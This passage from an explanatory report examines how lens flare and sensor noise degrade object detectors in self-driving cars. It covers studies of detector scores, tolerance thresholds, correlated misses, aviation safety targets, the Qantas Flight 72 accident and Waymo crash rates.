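Darkness made the problem worse. With the phone 5 metres from the car, Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness. A system with a threshold of 0.50 would still have reported the car in all of those frames. At 3 metres, the lights saturated much of the image, and at 30 metres, where the car filled only 0.9 percent of the frame, their glow hid it. The worst frames at both distances contained no detection of the car. A car on a motorway has to react from much farther away than 30 metres, and the experiments did not test those distances.

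Feldman and colleagues also collected 243 YouTube videos of emergency vehicles, with a variety of cameras, angles and lights. On the test portion, standard versions of YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and SSD gave average scores of 0.50, 0.63 and 0.49, and 51, 71 and 47 percent of their detections scored above 0.5. These figures suggest the problem extends beyond a few staged recordings. But there is no footage of the same scenes with the lights off, so darkness, distance or poor video quality may account for some of the low scores.

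All of these results come from general-purpose detectors trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Feldman and colleagues had no access to the detectors installed in Teslas or other cars, and they state that the crashes may have had other causes. They also could not explain why the radar on some of the cars had failed to prevent a collision. The US road-safety regulator told them that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights, but it did not give a cause.

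The experiments also don't show how much of the effect is lens flare in the strict sense. A car's roof lights shine on its paint and the ground around it, which would change the image even with a perfect lens. Feldman and colleagues attribute the changed colours to flare but did not separate it from this illumination. Either way, the detectors stopped detecting a car while its lights were flashing, which most drivers would take as a sure sign of a vehicle.

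### The average loss over thousands of images

Experiments with synthetic flare cover far more scenes and show smaller losses. Their usual metric is average precision (AP), which rates a detector across all score thresholds. Lowering the threshold step by step admits more detections and traces a curve of precision against recall. AP is the area under that curve, and a perfect detector has an AP of 1.

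In *Lens Flare-Aware Detector in Autonomous Driving*, Ma and Aelterman (2024) added flare to 10,000 images from BDD100K, a large collection of labelled driving images. They added one flare at the brightest point of each daytime image and up to six to each night-time image, on lamps and headlights located by software. The detector was a medium-sized YOLOv5 trained on BDD100K images without added flare. For each detection, they measured flare intensity as the average squared change in pixel value. They called flare moderate above 10,000 and severe above 15,000, with severe flare meaning a typical change of more than 122 steps on the 255-step scale.

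AP for vehicles fell from 0.642 among detections with at least moderate flare to 0.593 among those with severe flare. For all classes together, it fell from 0.625 to 0.599. The loss of 0.05 for vehicles is modest, since severe flare alters pixels by almost half of the available range.

For traffic lights, AP rose from 0.700 to 0.759, and for traffic signs from 0.695 to 0.731. Severe flare is unlikely to make a traffic light easier to detect, so the two groups probably contain different objects. Ma and Aelterman noticed a smaller rise for cars under the heaviest flare and traced it to the group's makeup, mostly low-scoring background patches that were easy to reject. They sorted the detector's own output by flare intensity, so a car that flare had hidden completely produced no candidate and belonged to neither group. The fall in AP may therefore understate the harm. Each group also included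 a sample of less affected detections, which would dilute the effect further.

The later work by Ma and colleagues gives another estimate. On images with synthetic flare, YOLOv5 had an AP of 0.641 for cars, which rose to 0.680 after software removed the flare. Ma and colleagues warn that this gain is inflated because the software was trained on many of the same flare patterns, so it is a poor guide to how well removal would work on a road. But that overlap probably also brings the cleaned images closer to the originals, which suggests that the gain roughly matches how much the flare had lowered AP. That would be around 0.04, close to the 2024 result.

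Newer detectors may lose more accuracy to flare. Ma and colleagues tested four, including YOLOv12, with their standard COCO training and no additional training on driving images. Their AP for cars was between 0.456 and 0.468 on images with synthetic flare and between 0.657 and 0.679 on ordinary driving images. The two sets contain different images from the same collection, and Ma and colleagues did not design the tests for comparison, so flare may not account for the whole gap of about 0.2. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that newer detectors are safer.

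### Traffic signs against the sun

The main dataset for real sunlight is *GLARE*, for which Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022) collected 2,157 dashboard camera images of American traffic signs in heavy sun glare around Orlando, Florida. They trained seven detectors in three ways: on LISA, an older collection of signs without excessive glare; on their own glare images; and on both together. They then tested all of them on glare images.

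The detectors scored an average of 19.4 when trained without glare, 39.6 when trained with it, and 42.3 when trained on the mixture. These figures are AP as a percentage, averaged over the types of sign and over stricter and looser rules for how closely a box must fit. The published 42.3 seems to be a slip, because the individual results for the mixture average 45.3. The seven detectors differed widely, with scores from 10.0 to 31.2 after training without glare.

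These results fit the electricity example from the previous section, where the model trained on clean readings did worse on noisy ones. But they don't isolate the effect of glare, because Gray and colleagues had no glare-free test set from the same roads, and the LISA images differ from theirs in camera, place and resolution as well as glare. About half of the sign types appeared in only one video, so some test frames came from the same videos as training frames, which would have favoured the detectors trained on glare images.

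### Why both kinds of result can be true

An average loss of 0.04 is compatible with a score that falls from 0.98 to 0.03. A detector that reports all of 100 cars with no false alarms has an AP of 1.00. If flare makes it miss four of the cars and doesn't affect the other 96, AP falls to 0.96. Small losses spread over many cars could produce the same fall. AP alone does not distinguish between these cases, although missing four cars completely is far more dangerous for anyone in or near them.

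AP also does not reflect when misses occur. Ten missed frames scattered over an hour lower it as much as ten in a row, but only a run of misses leaves a car without information about what is ahead. Flare from the low sun or from flashing lights tends to persist or recur as the car approaches, so the misses it causes are likely to come close together. The extreme frames in the emergency-light experiments show that a detector's score can collapse, but not how often this happens. Under the red and blue lights, a fifth of Faster R-CNN's scores were below 0.4, which is probably a better guide to a bad case than the single score of 0.03.

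Tests with synthetic flare can't show how common bad cases are, because the experimenters choose which images receive it. Gray and colleagues' footage from sunny Florida roads gives a hint. Of their 463 videos, 163 contained some sun glare, but the clips they used, which showed glare and a traffic sign together, came to about 18 minutes out of 40 hours, or less than 1 percent of the recorded time.

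Synthetic flare also doesn't behave quite like real flare. *FlareX* criticises the older flare collections, which both Ghent studies by Ma and colleagues used, for leaving out multiple reflections and lamps that are not round. The usual method also ignores the link between a lamp's distance and the brightness of its flare. It adds flare to a finished photograph, whose exposure the camera chose for a scene without that flare. It also treats each frame separately, so it doesn't reproduce flashing or the bursts of flare that occur under street lamps.

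The same scene can be photographed with and without real flare if nothing in it moves. *FlareX* collected 100 such pairs by photographing each scene with flare, then again with an eye-test paddle blocking the lamp, which removes both scatter and ghosts. It used the pairs to judge the quality of pictures after flare removal. The same technique could measure how much real flare lowers a detector's scores, at least for parked cars and people standing still.

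## What is a tolerance threshold, and how is one calculated?

A tolerance threshold is the highest acceptable rate of harmful errors in an application. A regulator, hospital or company has to choose it, because nothing about the model determines how much harm is acceptable. Simple arithmetic then gives the highest rate at which noise may change the model's decisions.

### The harm formula

Let n be the number of decisions a system makes in some period, f the chance that noise flips a decision, and h the chance that a flipped decision does harm. A flip here means that the system decides differently from how it would have decided on the clean input. The expected number of harmful errors in the period is

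H = n × f × h.

If the tolerance threshold for the same period is T harmful errors, H stays within it only if

f ≤ T / (n × h).

The right-hand side is the highest acceptable flip rate. The term h is the chance of harm among flipped decisions, which may be higher than among decisions in general, for instance when the sun that causes the flare also dazzles other drivers.

*Safety*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Planning for Mistakes*, describes the usual practice of ranking risks by the likelihood of an accident multiplied by its severity. In the formula above, T accounts for severity, because people will accept far more wasted evenings than deaths.

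Suppose the same noise flips one decision in 1,000 in three different systems. All the numbers here are invented.

A streaming service makes 10 million film suggestions a day, and one in ten flipped suggestions wastes someone's evening. The service accepts 100,000 wasted evenings a day.

A cancer screening programme uses a model to read 100,000 scans a year after a radiologist has read them. A flip does harm only if the scan shows a cancer that the radiologist has missed. One scan in 100 shows a cancer, and the radiologist misses one in five of those, so h is 0.002. The programme accepts one missed cancer a year due to noise.

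Suppose a fleet of cars faces 100,000 emergencies a year in which a car must brake automatically to be sure of missing a pedestrian. If noise prevents the braking, the car hits the pedestrian half the time. The regulator accepts one such collision a year.

| Use | Decisions (n) | Chance that a flip does harm (h) | Expected harm at one flip in 1,000 | Tolerance threshold (T) | Highest acceptable flip rate |
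|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film suggestions | 10 million a day | 0.1 | 1,000 wasted evenings a day | 100,000 a day | 0.1 |
| Second reader of scans | 100,000 a year | 0.002 | 0.2 missed cancers a year | 1 a year | 0.005 |
| Emergency braking | 100,000 a year | 0.5 | 50 people hit a year | 1 a year | 0.00002 |

The noise is 1/100 of the limit for films, 1/5 of the limit for scans and 50 times the limit for braking. Scans and braking have the same n and T, so the 250-fold difference between their limits is due entirely to h. The radiologist keeps h low for scans, as long as the noise does not mislead them too.

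False alarms need a separate calculation. They can make a car brake on an empty road, and chances for that are far more common than emergencies. If a million cars each drive 300 hours a year and make one braking decision a second, they make about a trillion decisions a year. Even one false alarm per billion decisions would cause about 1,000 cases of needless braking a year across the whole fleet.

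### How the score margin sets the flip rate

For a detector, the flip that matters most is usually a miss, and its probability depends on the score margin. Suppose a pedestrian usually has a confidence score of 0.80 and the detection threshold is 0.50, so her score margin is 0.30. If noise shifts the score up and down along a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of a miss is

P(miss) = Φ(−0.30/σ),

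where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. (A score cannot exceed 1, so the curve is an approximation, but only its lower end matters here.)

Raising σ from 0.10 to 0.15 reduces the margin from 3 standard deviations to 2 and raises the miss rate from 0.00135 to 0.0228. A 50% increase in noise therefore causes about 17 times as many misses.

Under a bell curve, a miss rate of one in a thousand requires a margin of about 3.1 standard deviations, and one in a billion requires about 6, so misses become a million times rarer with less than double the margin. The three limits in the table correspond to margins of about 1.3, 2.6 and 4.1 standard deviations, so even the limit for emergency braking looks achievable.

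### Why flare breaks this picture

Ordinary sensor noise changes every frame a little, whereas flare changes a few frames a lot. Let q be the share of frames in which flare strikes and r the chance that it then causes a miss. The overall miss rate is

P(miss) = (1 − q) × Φ(−m/σ) + q × r,

where m is the score margin. If flare strikes one frame in 10,000 and causes a miss half the time, the second term is 5 in 100,000. It does not contain σ, so a less noisy sensor would not reduce it. With σ = 0.05, the pedestrian has a margin of 6 standard deviations and ordinary noise causes about one miss in a billion frames, while flare causes 50,000 times as many. If a single frame decided each emergency, the system would exceed the limit for braking.

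Flare can cause misses while barely changing the standard deviation. Suppose it lowers the pedestrian's score by 0.40 in half of the affected frames and leaves it unchanged in the rest. The standard deviation over all frames rises from 0.0500 to 0.0501, so an engineer who assumed a bell curve would still calculate a miss rate of about one in a billion. The engineer probably wouldn't discover the mistake by testing 10,000 random frames, because there is a 61 percent chance that none of them would contain a miss.

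A larger score margin helps only if it exceeds the drop that flare causes. For a drop of 0.40, the pedestrian's usual score would have to be at least 0.90.

The figure of one frame in 10,000 is invented but plausible. Clips with glare and a traffic sign made up about 0.75 percent of Gray and colleagues' footage, so if only one in 100 frames in those clips led to a miss, the rate across all the footage would be 0.75 in 10,000.

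*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) handles rare large errors separately for this reason. It counts a large enough perception error as a component failure instead of an extreme value of the component's everyday inaccuracy.

### From missed frames to a missed warning

A vehicle can combine several frames, which can make a mediocre detector good enough. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how this works for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign.

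The calculation starts from the severity of a missing warning. The safety assessment rates a missing warning as minor because pilots also look for the signs themselves, and it sets an acceptable rate of one per 1,000 flight hours. An earlier study of the system had allotted part of this allowance, 4 in 10,000 flights, to signs that the model fails to detect. Pai adjusts this figure for the number of signs per flight and the length of a flight to get 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

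The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6. A warning therefore fails when the model misses the sign in 7 or more. If the model misses each image independently with probability p, the chance of that is

P(no warning) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This equals the target of 2 in 10,000 at p = 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which brings the failure rate down to about 5 in 100,000. A model that misses the sign in one image out of ten can therefore support a warning that fails once in 20,000 taxi operations.

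That result assumes that misses are independent across images, but flare from a low sun can last through all 12. Suppose flare occurs on one taxi operation in 1,000 and, in half of those operations, hides the sign in every image. Flare alone would then cause 5 missed warnings in 10,000 operations, two and a half times the target. The miss rate per image would rise by less than 0.001, so an engineer who tested images one at a time would hardly notice the increase.

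Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. The calculation assumes independence only to set the requirements, and engineers must then verify the system on data in which the images are dependent. The calculation also assumes that the camera reproduces the scene faithfully, so it does not account for flare. Pai leaves robustness to abnormal inputs for future work and proposes reserving part of the permitted error rate for errors on such inputs.

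### Targets in aviation and on the road

Aviation sets stricter limits for more serious failures. *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025) lists four classes, from minor failures, limited to one per 1,000 flight hours, to catastrophic ones, limited to one per billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the strictest limit as a share of an overall goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each can occur at only a hundredth of that rate, or once per billion hours.

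*System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes one acceptable way for makers of large aircraft to show that their systems comply with FAA rules. The circular is not law, and a manufacturer may propose another method. The underlying rule also requires that no single fault be able to bring down the aircraft, however low the calculated probability of that fault.

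*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) collects limits from several other fields. For general industrial equipment, it cites the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety integrity levels, which run from 1 to 4. Equipment that runs continuously has a limit per hour, and equipment that acts only when needed has a limit per use.

| Application | Highest acceptable rate | Source |
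|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, catastrophic failure | 1 per billion flight hours | *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* |
| Aircraft, hazardous failure | 1 per 10 million flight hours | Same |
| Aircraft, major failure | 1 per 100,000 flight hours | Same |
| Aircraft, minor failure | 1 per 1,000 flight hours | Same |
| Road vehicle | 1 per 100 million driving hours | Goldman and Tsotsos |
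| Industrial equipment used occasionally, level 4 | 1 per 10,000 uses | Same |
| Industrial equipment used occasionally, level 1 | 1 per 10 uses | Same |
| UK nuclear reactor failure that could kill over 100 people | 1 per 10 million years | Same |

ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, has the same figure of one per 100 million hours for its most demanding class, but only for random hardware failures. Lens flare is not a hardware failure, so the figure doesn't apply to it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards from systems working as designed.

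Aviation makes a similar distinction, setting numerical targets only for hardware. Pai explains that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead demand a more rigorous development process where failures would be more serious. Pai expects regulators to extend numerical targets to machine-learned components, whose errors engineers can count even though nothing has broken. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) attributes the limit of one in a billion to DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, which conflicts with Pai's account.

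Current models seem to be far from such targets. Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, quotes George Pappas, who chaired a US National Academies committee on the subject, as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, whereas safety-critical systems need an error rate of one in a billion. The committee's report, *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), gives 97.0 percent as the best result on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs.

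Comparing an error rate of 3 percent with one in a billion exaggerates the gap, a factor of 30 million, because the first figure counts errors per photograph and the second counts failures of a whole system. If misses were independent, a miss rate of 2 percent per image would bring missed warnings below one in a billion with Pai's 12 images and the same rule for confirming a sign. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from conditions, such as flare, that spoil many images in a row.

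The National Academies report similarly finds that learned components fall short because they rely on "statistical assumptions that discount rare events" and can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. It describes an alternative in which engineers divide those conditions into scenarios and set a separate accuracy target for each, with stricter targets where errors do more harm. If low sun were one of the scenarios, engineers would check its miss rate separately, so they would see a rate of one half under flare even if the average across all conditions were 5 in 100,000.

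### When a low average error is enough

Training normally minimises a model's average error over its training examples. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) argue that this is enough for some applications but not others.

It is sufficient for what they call Type B applications, such as placing advertisements, recommending media and filtering spam. An error there does little harm, and a company can measure the average reliably over millions or billions of clicks. In Type A applications, such as medical robots, self-driving cars, loan approval and prison sentencing, an error can seriously harm someone within a short time, and the training data may not represent the conditions in which the system will work.

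Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Under epistemic uncertainty, the probabilities are partly or wholly unknown for lack of information. Minimising average error addresses only risk.

A carmaker, for example, may not know how often flare occurs. Suppose a standard detector misses 10 pedestrians per million in clear frames and half of all pedestrians in frames with flare. Another detector, trained on flare, misses 20 per million in clear frames and a tenth of all pedestrians in frames with flare.

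| Share of frames with flare | Misses per million, standard detector | Misses per million, flare-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 21 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 510 | 120 |

If the test images contain flare once in 100,000 frames, the standard detector has the lower average error and the carmaker will choose it. On roads with flare once in 1,000 frames, that choice causes 390 extra misses per million frames. Choosing the other detector for roads with flare once in 100,000 frames causes only 6 extra misses per million.

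For such cases, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose measuring how far each model falls short of the best model at every plausible value of the unknown quantity, then choosing the model whose largest shortfall is smallest. Here, this criterion selects the flare-trained detector, even though the carmaker doesn't know how common flare is.

The boundary between the two types is open to dispute. *Safety* argues that even video recommendations can cause stress and that social media feeds can contribute to mental health problems, but Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude harm that is delayed and hypothetical.

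The harm formula shows why this disagreement matters. In the streaming example, noise flips 10,000 suggestions a day, so if one flip in a million did serious harm, there would be one such case every 100 days. Varshney and Alemzadeh dropped the labels Type A and Type B in a later version of their paper but kept the same argument.

### Can anyone verify a rate this low?

A limit of one failure in a billion hours is of little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failure in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance falls to 5 percent when N ≈ 3/p, so it takes about 3 billion hours without a failure to rule out a rate above one per billion hours with 95 percent confidence. That is over 340,000 years for one aircraft. Testing the road-vehicle limit of one failure per 100 million hours would take 1,000 cars driving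 day and night for 34 years.

Even Pai's much looser limit needs a large sample. Pai calculates that an engineer needs at least 26,393 independent images to keep the gap between measured and true error within 0.012, with at most one chance in 1,000 of exceeding it. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as many images. Pai notes that the formula is pessimistic and that other methods may need fewer.

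Goldman and Tsotsos argue that more images won't solve the problem, because test sets are not random samples of the images a model will process in use. People who build test sets usually choose categories and fill them with whatever images are convenient to collect, so the usual margins of error do not apply. A million correct answers on frames without flare would not show how well the detector works on frames with flare. Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on its accuracy.

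They do allow exceptions, such as a collection of every X-ray a hospital takes in a year, if X-rays there change little from year to year. Continuous recordings from a fleet of cars would come closer to qualifying than pictures collected from the web, though only for the roads and seasons the fleet covers.

Engineers can also calculate the overall failure rate from parts they measure separately. Aviation engineers calculate the probability of a rare failure from the failure rates of the components, and the same approach works for flare. In the braking example, the limit is 2 in 100,000. If flare strikes one frame in 10,000 and each braking decision depends on a single frame, the detector may miss at most 20 percent of pedestrians under flare. Engineers could measure that miss rate to within about 4 points with 400 independent encounters with flare, whereas a direct test of the overall rate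 would need 150,000 emergencies without a miss. They can estimate the frequency of flare from recordings of ordinary driving.

Multiplying rates this way covers only the causes someone has thought of. The National Academies report adds that learned components depend on training data that includes every important variation they will meet in new conditions, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

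The multiplication is also wrong when supposedly independent safeguards share a weakness. Two independent safeguards that each fail about once in 30,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and each would need only about 95,000 failure-free hours of testing. But if sun glare disables both once in a million hours, they fail together 1,000 times too often.

Rejecting a system takes much less evidence than approving one. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 200 of the 400 encounters with flare, its estimated miss rate from flare alone is 5 in 100,000. That is well above the limit for emergency braking, so a carmaker can reject the detector without waiting for billions of hours of driving.

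## Why are self-driving cars more exposed than most other uses?

A missed pedestrian leads to a collision only if the car doesn't correct the error in time. The time margin is the time between an error and the last moment the system can correct it. On a fast road this margin can be under two seconds, and flare from a low sun can easily last longer.

### How much time a car has

At 65 mph, a car travels 29 metres a second, or 58 metres in two seconds. If its camera records 30 frames a second, the car moves about 1 metre between frames. Braking hard at 7 m/s², it needs v²/2a = 29²/14, or about 60 metres, to stop. That excludes the distance it covers while the software confirms a detection and the brakes respond.

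Suppose the detector can first recognise a pedestrian at 100 metres. The car has to start braking 60 metres away from her, so the detector has 40 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to detect her. If the software and brakes need half a second to respond, only 0.9 seconds remain. The table leaves out that response time and shows what happens if flare then hides her for two seconds.

| Speed | Distance per frame | Distance to stop | Time margin from 100 metres | Result of a two-second miss |
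|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.4 m | 9 m | 8.1 s | Stops 69 m before her |
| 45 mph | 0.7 m | 29 m | 3.5 s | Stops 31 m before her |
| 65 mph | 1.0 m | 60 m | 1.4 s | Hits her at about 36 mph |

Higher speed shortens the time margin because braking distance grows with the square of the speed and the car covers the remaining distance faster. The margin can also be short at low speed. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph, the detector has about half a second to detect them if the car is to stop in time.

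### Misses that last

As in Pai's taxiway example, a mediocre detector can be good enough if its misses are independent. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing her in ten particular frames in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But if one streak of flare covers her in all ten frames, a miss in one makes misses in the other nine almost certain, and the chance stays near 10 percent. Those ten frames last a third of a second, in which a car at 65 mph travels about 10 metres.

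Real cases can lie anywhere between these extremes. If c is the chance that one miss follows another, the chance of ten in a row is 0.1 × c⁹.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss (c) | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 10 percent (independent) | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50 percent | 1 in 5,000 |
| 90 percent | 1 in 26 |
| 100 percent (one flare covers all ten frames) | 1 in 10 |

The miss rate per frame is 10 percent in all four cases. A faster camera wouldn't help much. At 60 frames a second, the car would record 20 images in the same third of a second, and the flare would cover her in all 20.

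Flare is also especially likely to stay over a person the car is about to hit. When a car drives straight ahead, a pedestrian standing in its path stays in nearly the same direction from the camera and only grows larger in the image. The sun also stays in the same direction, so the flare it causes stays in the same place in the image. A pedestrian at the side of the road would drift out of the flare as the car approached, but one in the car's path may stay behind it until she appears too large for it to cover.

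Flashing lights cause shorter, recurring gaps in detection. The emergency lights that Feldman and colleagues filmed made detectors' scores rise and fall about 1.3 times a second, and a car at 65 mph travels 22 metres during each cycle. Software can bridge such a gap by tracking objects from earlier frames, but only if the detector had already found them.

### Braking is not a safe default

A self-driving car at speed has no safe option when its software is unsure what it sees. If the software can't tell whether the shape ahead is a pedestrian or a ghost image, driving on may kill someone, while braking hard may cause a crash from behind. Many other systems can avoid harm by not deciding when they are unsure. A spam filter can leave a doubtful message in the inbox, and a program that reads scans can pass a doubtful one to a doctor.

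Suppose a car travelling at 65 mph brakes at 7 m/s² for a ghost image. A second car is following 29 metres behind at the same speed, a gap of one second, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. By the time the second driver brakes equally hard, the first car is 10.5 m/s (23 mph) slower, and that difference remains until they collide about two seconds later. Gentle braking would make a false alarm less dangerous, but the car would need more distance to stop for a real pedestrian.

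Crash statistics rarely record whether a car had a good reason to brake, so the closest evidence on needless braking is how often other vehicles run into driverless cars from behind. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared human drivers with driverless taxis from Waymo, the only operator for which they had usable mileage data. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often per mile than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind only 40 percent less often. That figure is based on just 13 such crashes, and its margin of error includes no difference.

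Abrupt braking may explain part of the gap between the two figures. But 28 of the 64 Waymo cars in the sample were standing still just before their crashes, and a cautious driver can also be hit while waiting at a red light. The data don't suggest that needless braking makes these cars more likely than human drivers to be hit from behind, at least on city streets.

### Many decisions, and many people at risk

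Self-driving cars also make so many decisions that even very rare errors add up, as in the earlier example of false alarms. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. If the cars averaged 20 mph, one camera on each car recording 30 frames a second would have captured about 1.5 trillion images.

Many of the people at risk from self-driving cars never agreed to that risk. A taxi passenger can choose a human driver instead, but a pedestrian has no say in which cars use the road, so a passenger's willingness to accept a risk doesn't settle what tolerance threshold is fair to people outside the car. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Neither crash is evidence about flare, but Teoh and colleagues describe how the two damaged public confidence and led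 to the closure of the programmes behind them.

### Qantas Flight 72

Brief input noise can injure people in aviation too. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when false sensor data led its flight computers to push the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reconstructed the accident in *In-flight upset* (2011).

The false data concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the Airbus A330's computers lower the nose when the angle becomes dangerous. Three units supplied readings of the angle to the computers, which checked the readings 25 times a second.

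For most kinds of data, the computers used the middle of the three readings, so one faulty unit could do little harm. For the angle of attack, they averaged the readings from units 1 and 2 instead, because the middle reading could be wrong. The sensors for units 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage, and both could give a misleading reading when the aircraft flew slightly sideways.

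A filter protected the average from false readings in three steps:

1. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle reading, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted more than 1 second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight.
3. Otherwise, when the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next readings from units 1 and 2 without first comparing them with the third.

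A single short spike could not get through because it ended before the computers checked the readings again, nor could a lasting fault, because the computers rejected the unit. But if a second short spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers treated it as valid.

On Flight 72, unit 1 began sending false spikes, many of them probably because its processor had labeled the value of one measurement as another. The computers filtered out almost all of them. Two minutes later, two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus reproduced what followed in a simulation, using readings of 50.6 degrees from unit 1 and 2.3 degrees from unit 2. The average was about 26 degrees, and the computers moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees.

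The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond to the captain's controls. It lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The first drop threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seatbelt to the ceiling, and a milder one followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew members were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

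The accident shows how a filter can work well against the noise its designers expected and fail against another pattern. Engineers introduced this gap in the early 1990s, when they redesigned the filter after test flights exposed a problem with the first version. Reviews, a safety assessment and simulations all failed to reveal it. In 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft had produced false spikes and stall warnings over 30 minutes with no reported effect on the flight path, because the spikes never had the timing that defeated the filter. The flight computers ran conventional software, so the accident reveals nothing about how neural networks respond to noise.

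The filter on Flight 72 stopped lasting errors but let through two short ones. A car that needs several frames to confirm a pedestrian has the opposite weakness and can tolerate short misses but not long ones. To design a filter, engineers therefore need to know how long a sensor's errors last and how they are spaced, as well as how often they occur.

This one error injured more people than almost any car crash, so driving is not the most exposed use by every measure. But the aircraft was thousands of metres up, so the crew had time to recover. The system was also slower to act near the ground. Below 500 feet, one of the two protections that lowered the nose acted only after a high reading had lasted two seconds, and the other worked only at high speed. A car on a motorway would travel 58 metres while waiting two seconds for confirmation.

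The failure was also rare. The ATSB found no other case in over 28 million flight hours, and one case in that time is within the aviation limit of one hazardous failure per 10 million hours. One event can't establish the rate precisely, though. If the true rate were 1.7 times the limit, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no more than one case. A car can meet low sun on any clear evening, so long misses are a more routine problem for drivers than badly timed spikes are for pilots.

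### The same flare with a day to spare

A farm camera might photograph a field every ten minutes for 12 hours a day, so that software can decide each night whether to water the crop. If the low sun spoils every picture in the last hour, the flare lasts far longer than any in the driving examples, but it affects only 6 of the 72 pictures, and the software can use the others. If the software still makes the wrong decision, it can usually correct the mistake the next night. That one-day margin is about 60,000 times as long as the 1.4 seconds on the motorway.

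### Crash rates of driverless taxis

The best available data suggest that Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers, which is evidence that driving isn't inevitably too exposed to automate. The cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026). They may therefore still detect a pedestrian when lens flare hides her from a camera.

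| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Compiled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | Waymo |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | Waymo |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | Waymo |
| Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% | Teoh and colleagues |
| Reportable crash with injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% | Teoh and colleagues |

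Waymo's own figures cover all 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It takes the crashes from reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator. It has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. To make the comparison with human drivers fairer, it gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts the human injury figures for crashes not reported to the police.

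The other figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and cover about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Teoh and colleagues wanted to count only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported. They narrowed 1,692 federal records to 736 usable incidents, read the descriptions and judged 22 percent serious enough to count, including doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. The reduction in crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. Austin had two crashes, too few to support a conclusion.

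The two sets of figures are not independent, because they cover some of the same miles and use the same federal crash reports and Waymo's own mileage count. The IIHS work is also a preprint, and its selection of crashes depends on judgement. Still, the two methods adjust for unreported crashes differently and give nearly the same reduction in injury crashes.

Both comparisons exclude freeways, which is their main limitation for the question of flare, because they don't cover the 65 mph case, where the time margin is shortest. Sixty of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS sample were on roads with a speed limit of 40 mph or less. The figures are evidence that the cars do well on city streets, where they usually have more time to recover from a miss.

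Neither source measures the effect of low sun. Teoh and colleagues group dawn and dusk with full daylight, so they don't separately list crashes in the hours when the sun is most likely to shine into a camera. Waymo's cars had 41 percent of their crashes in the dark, compared with 27 percent for human drivers. But taxis may drive more at night than other cars, and without a breakdown of mileage by light, these figures don't show that Waymo's cars are worse at night.

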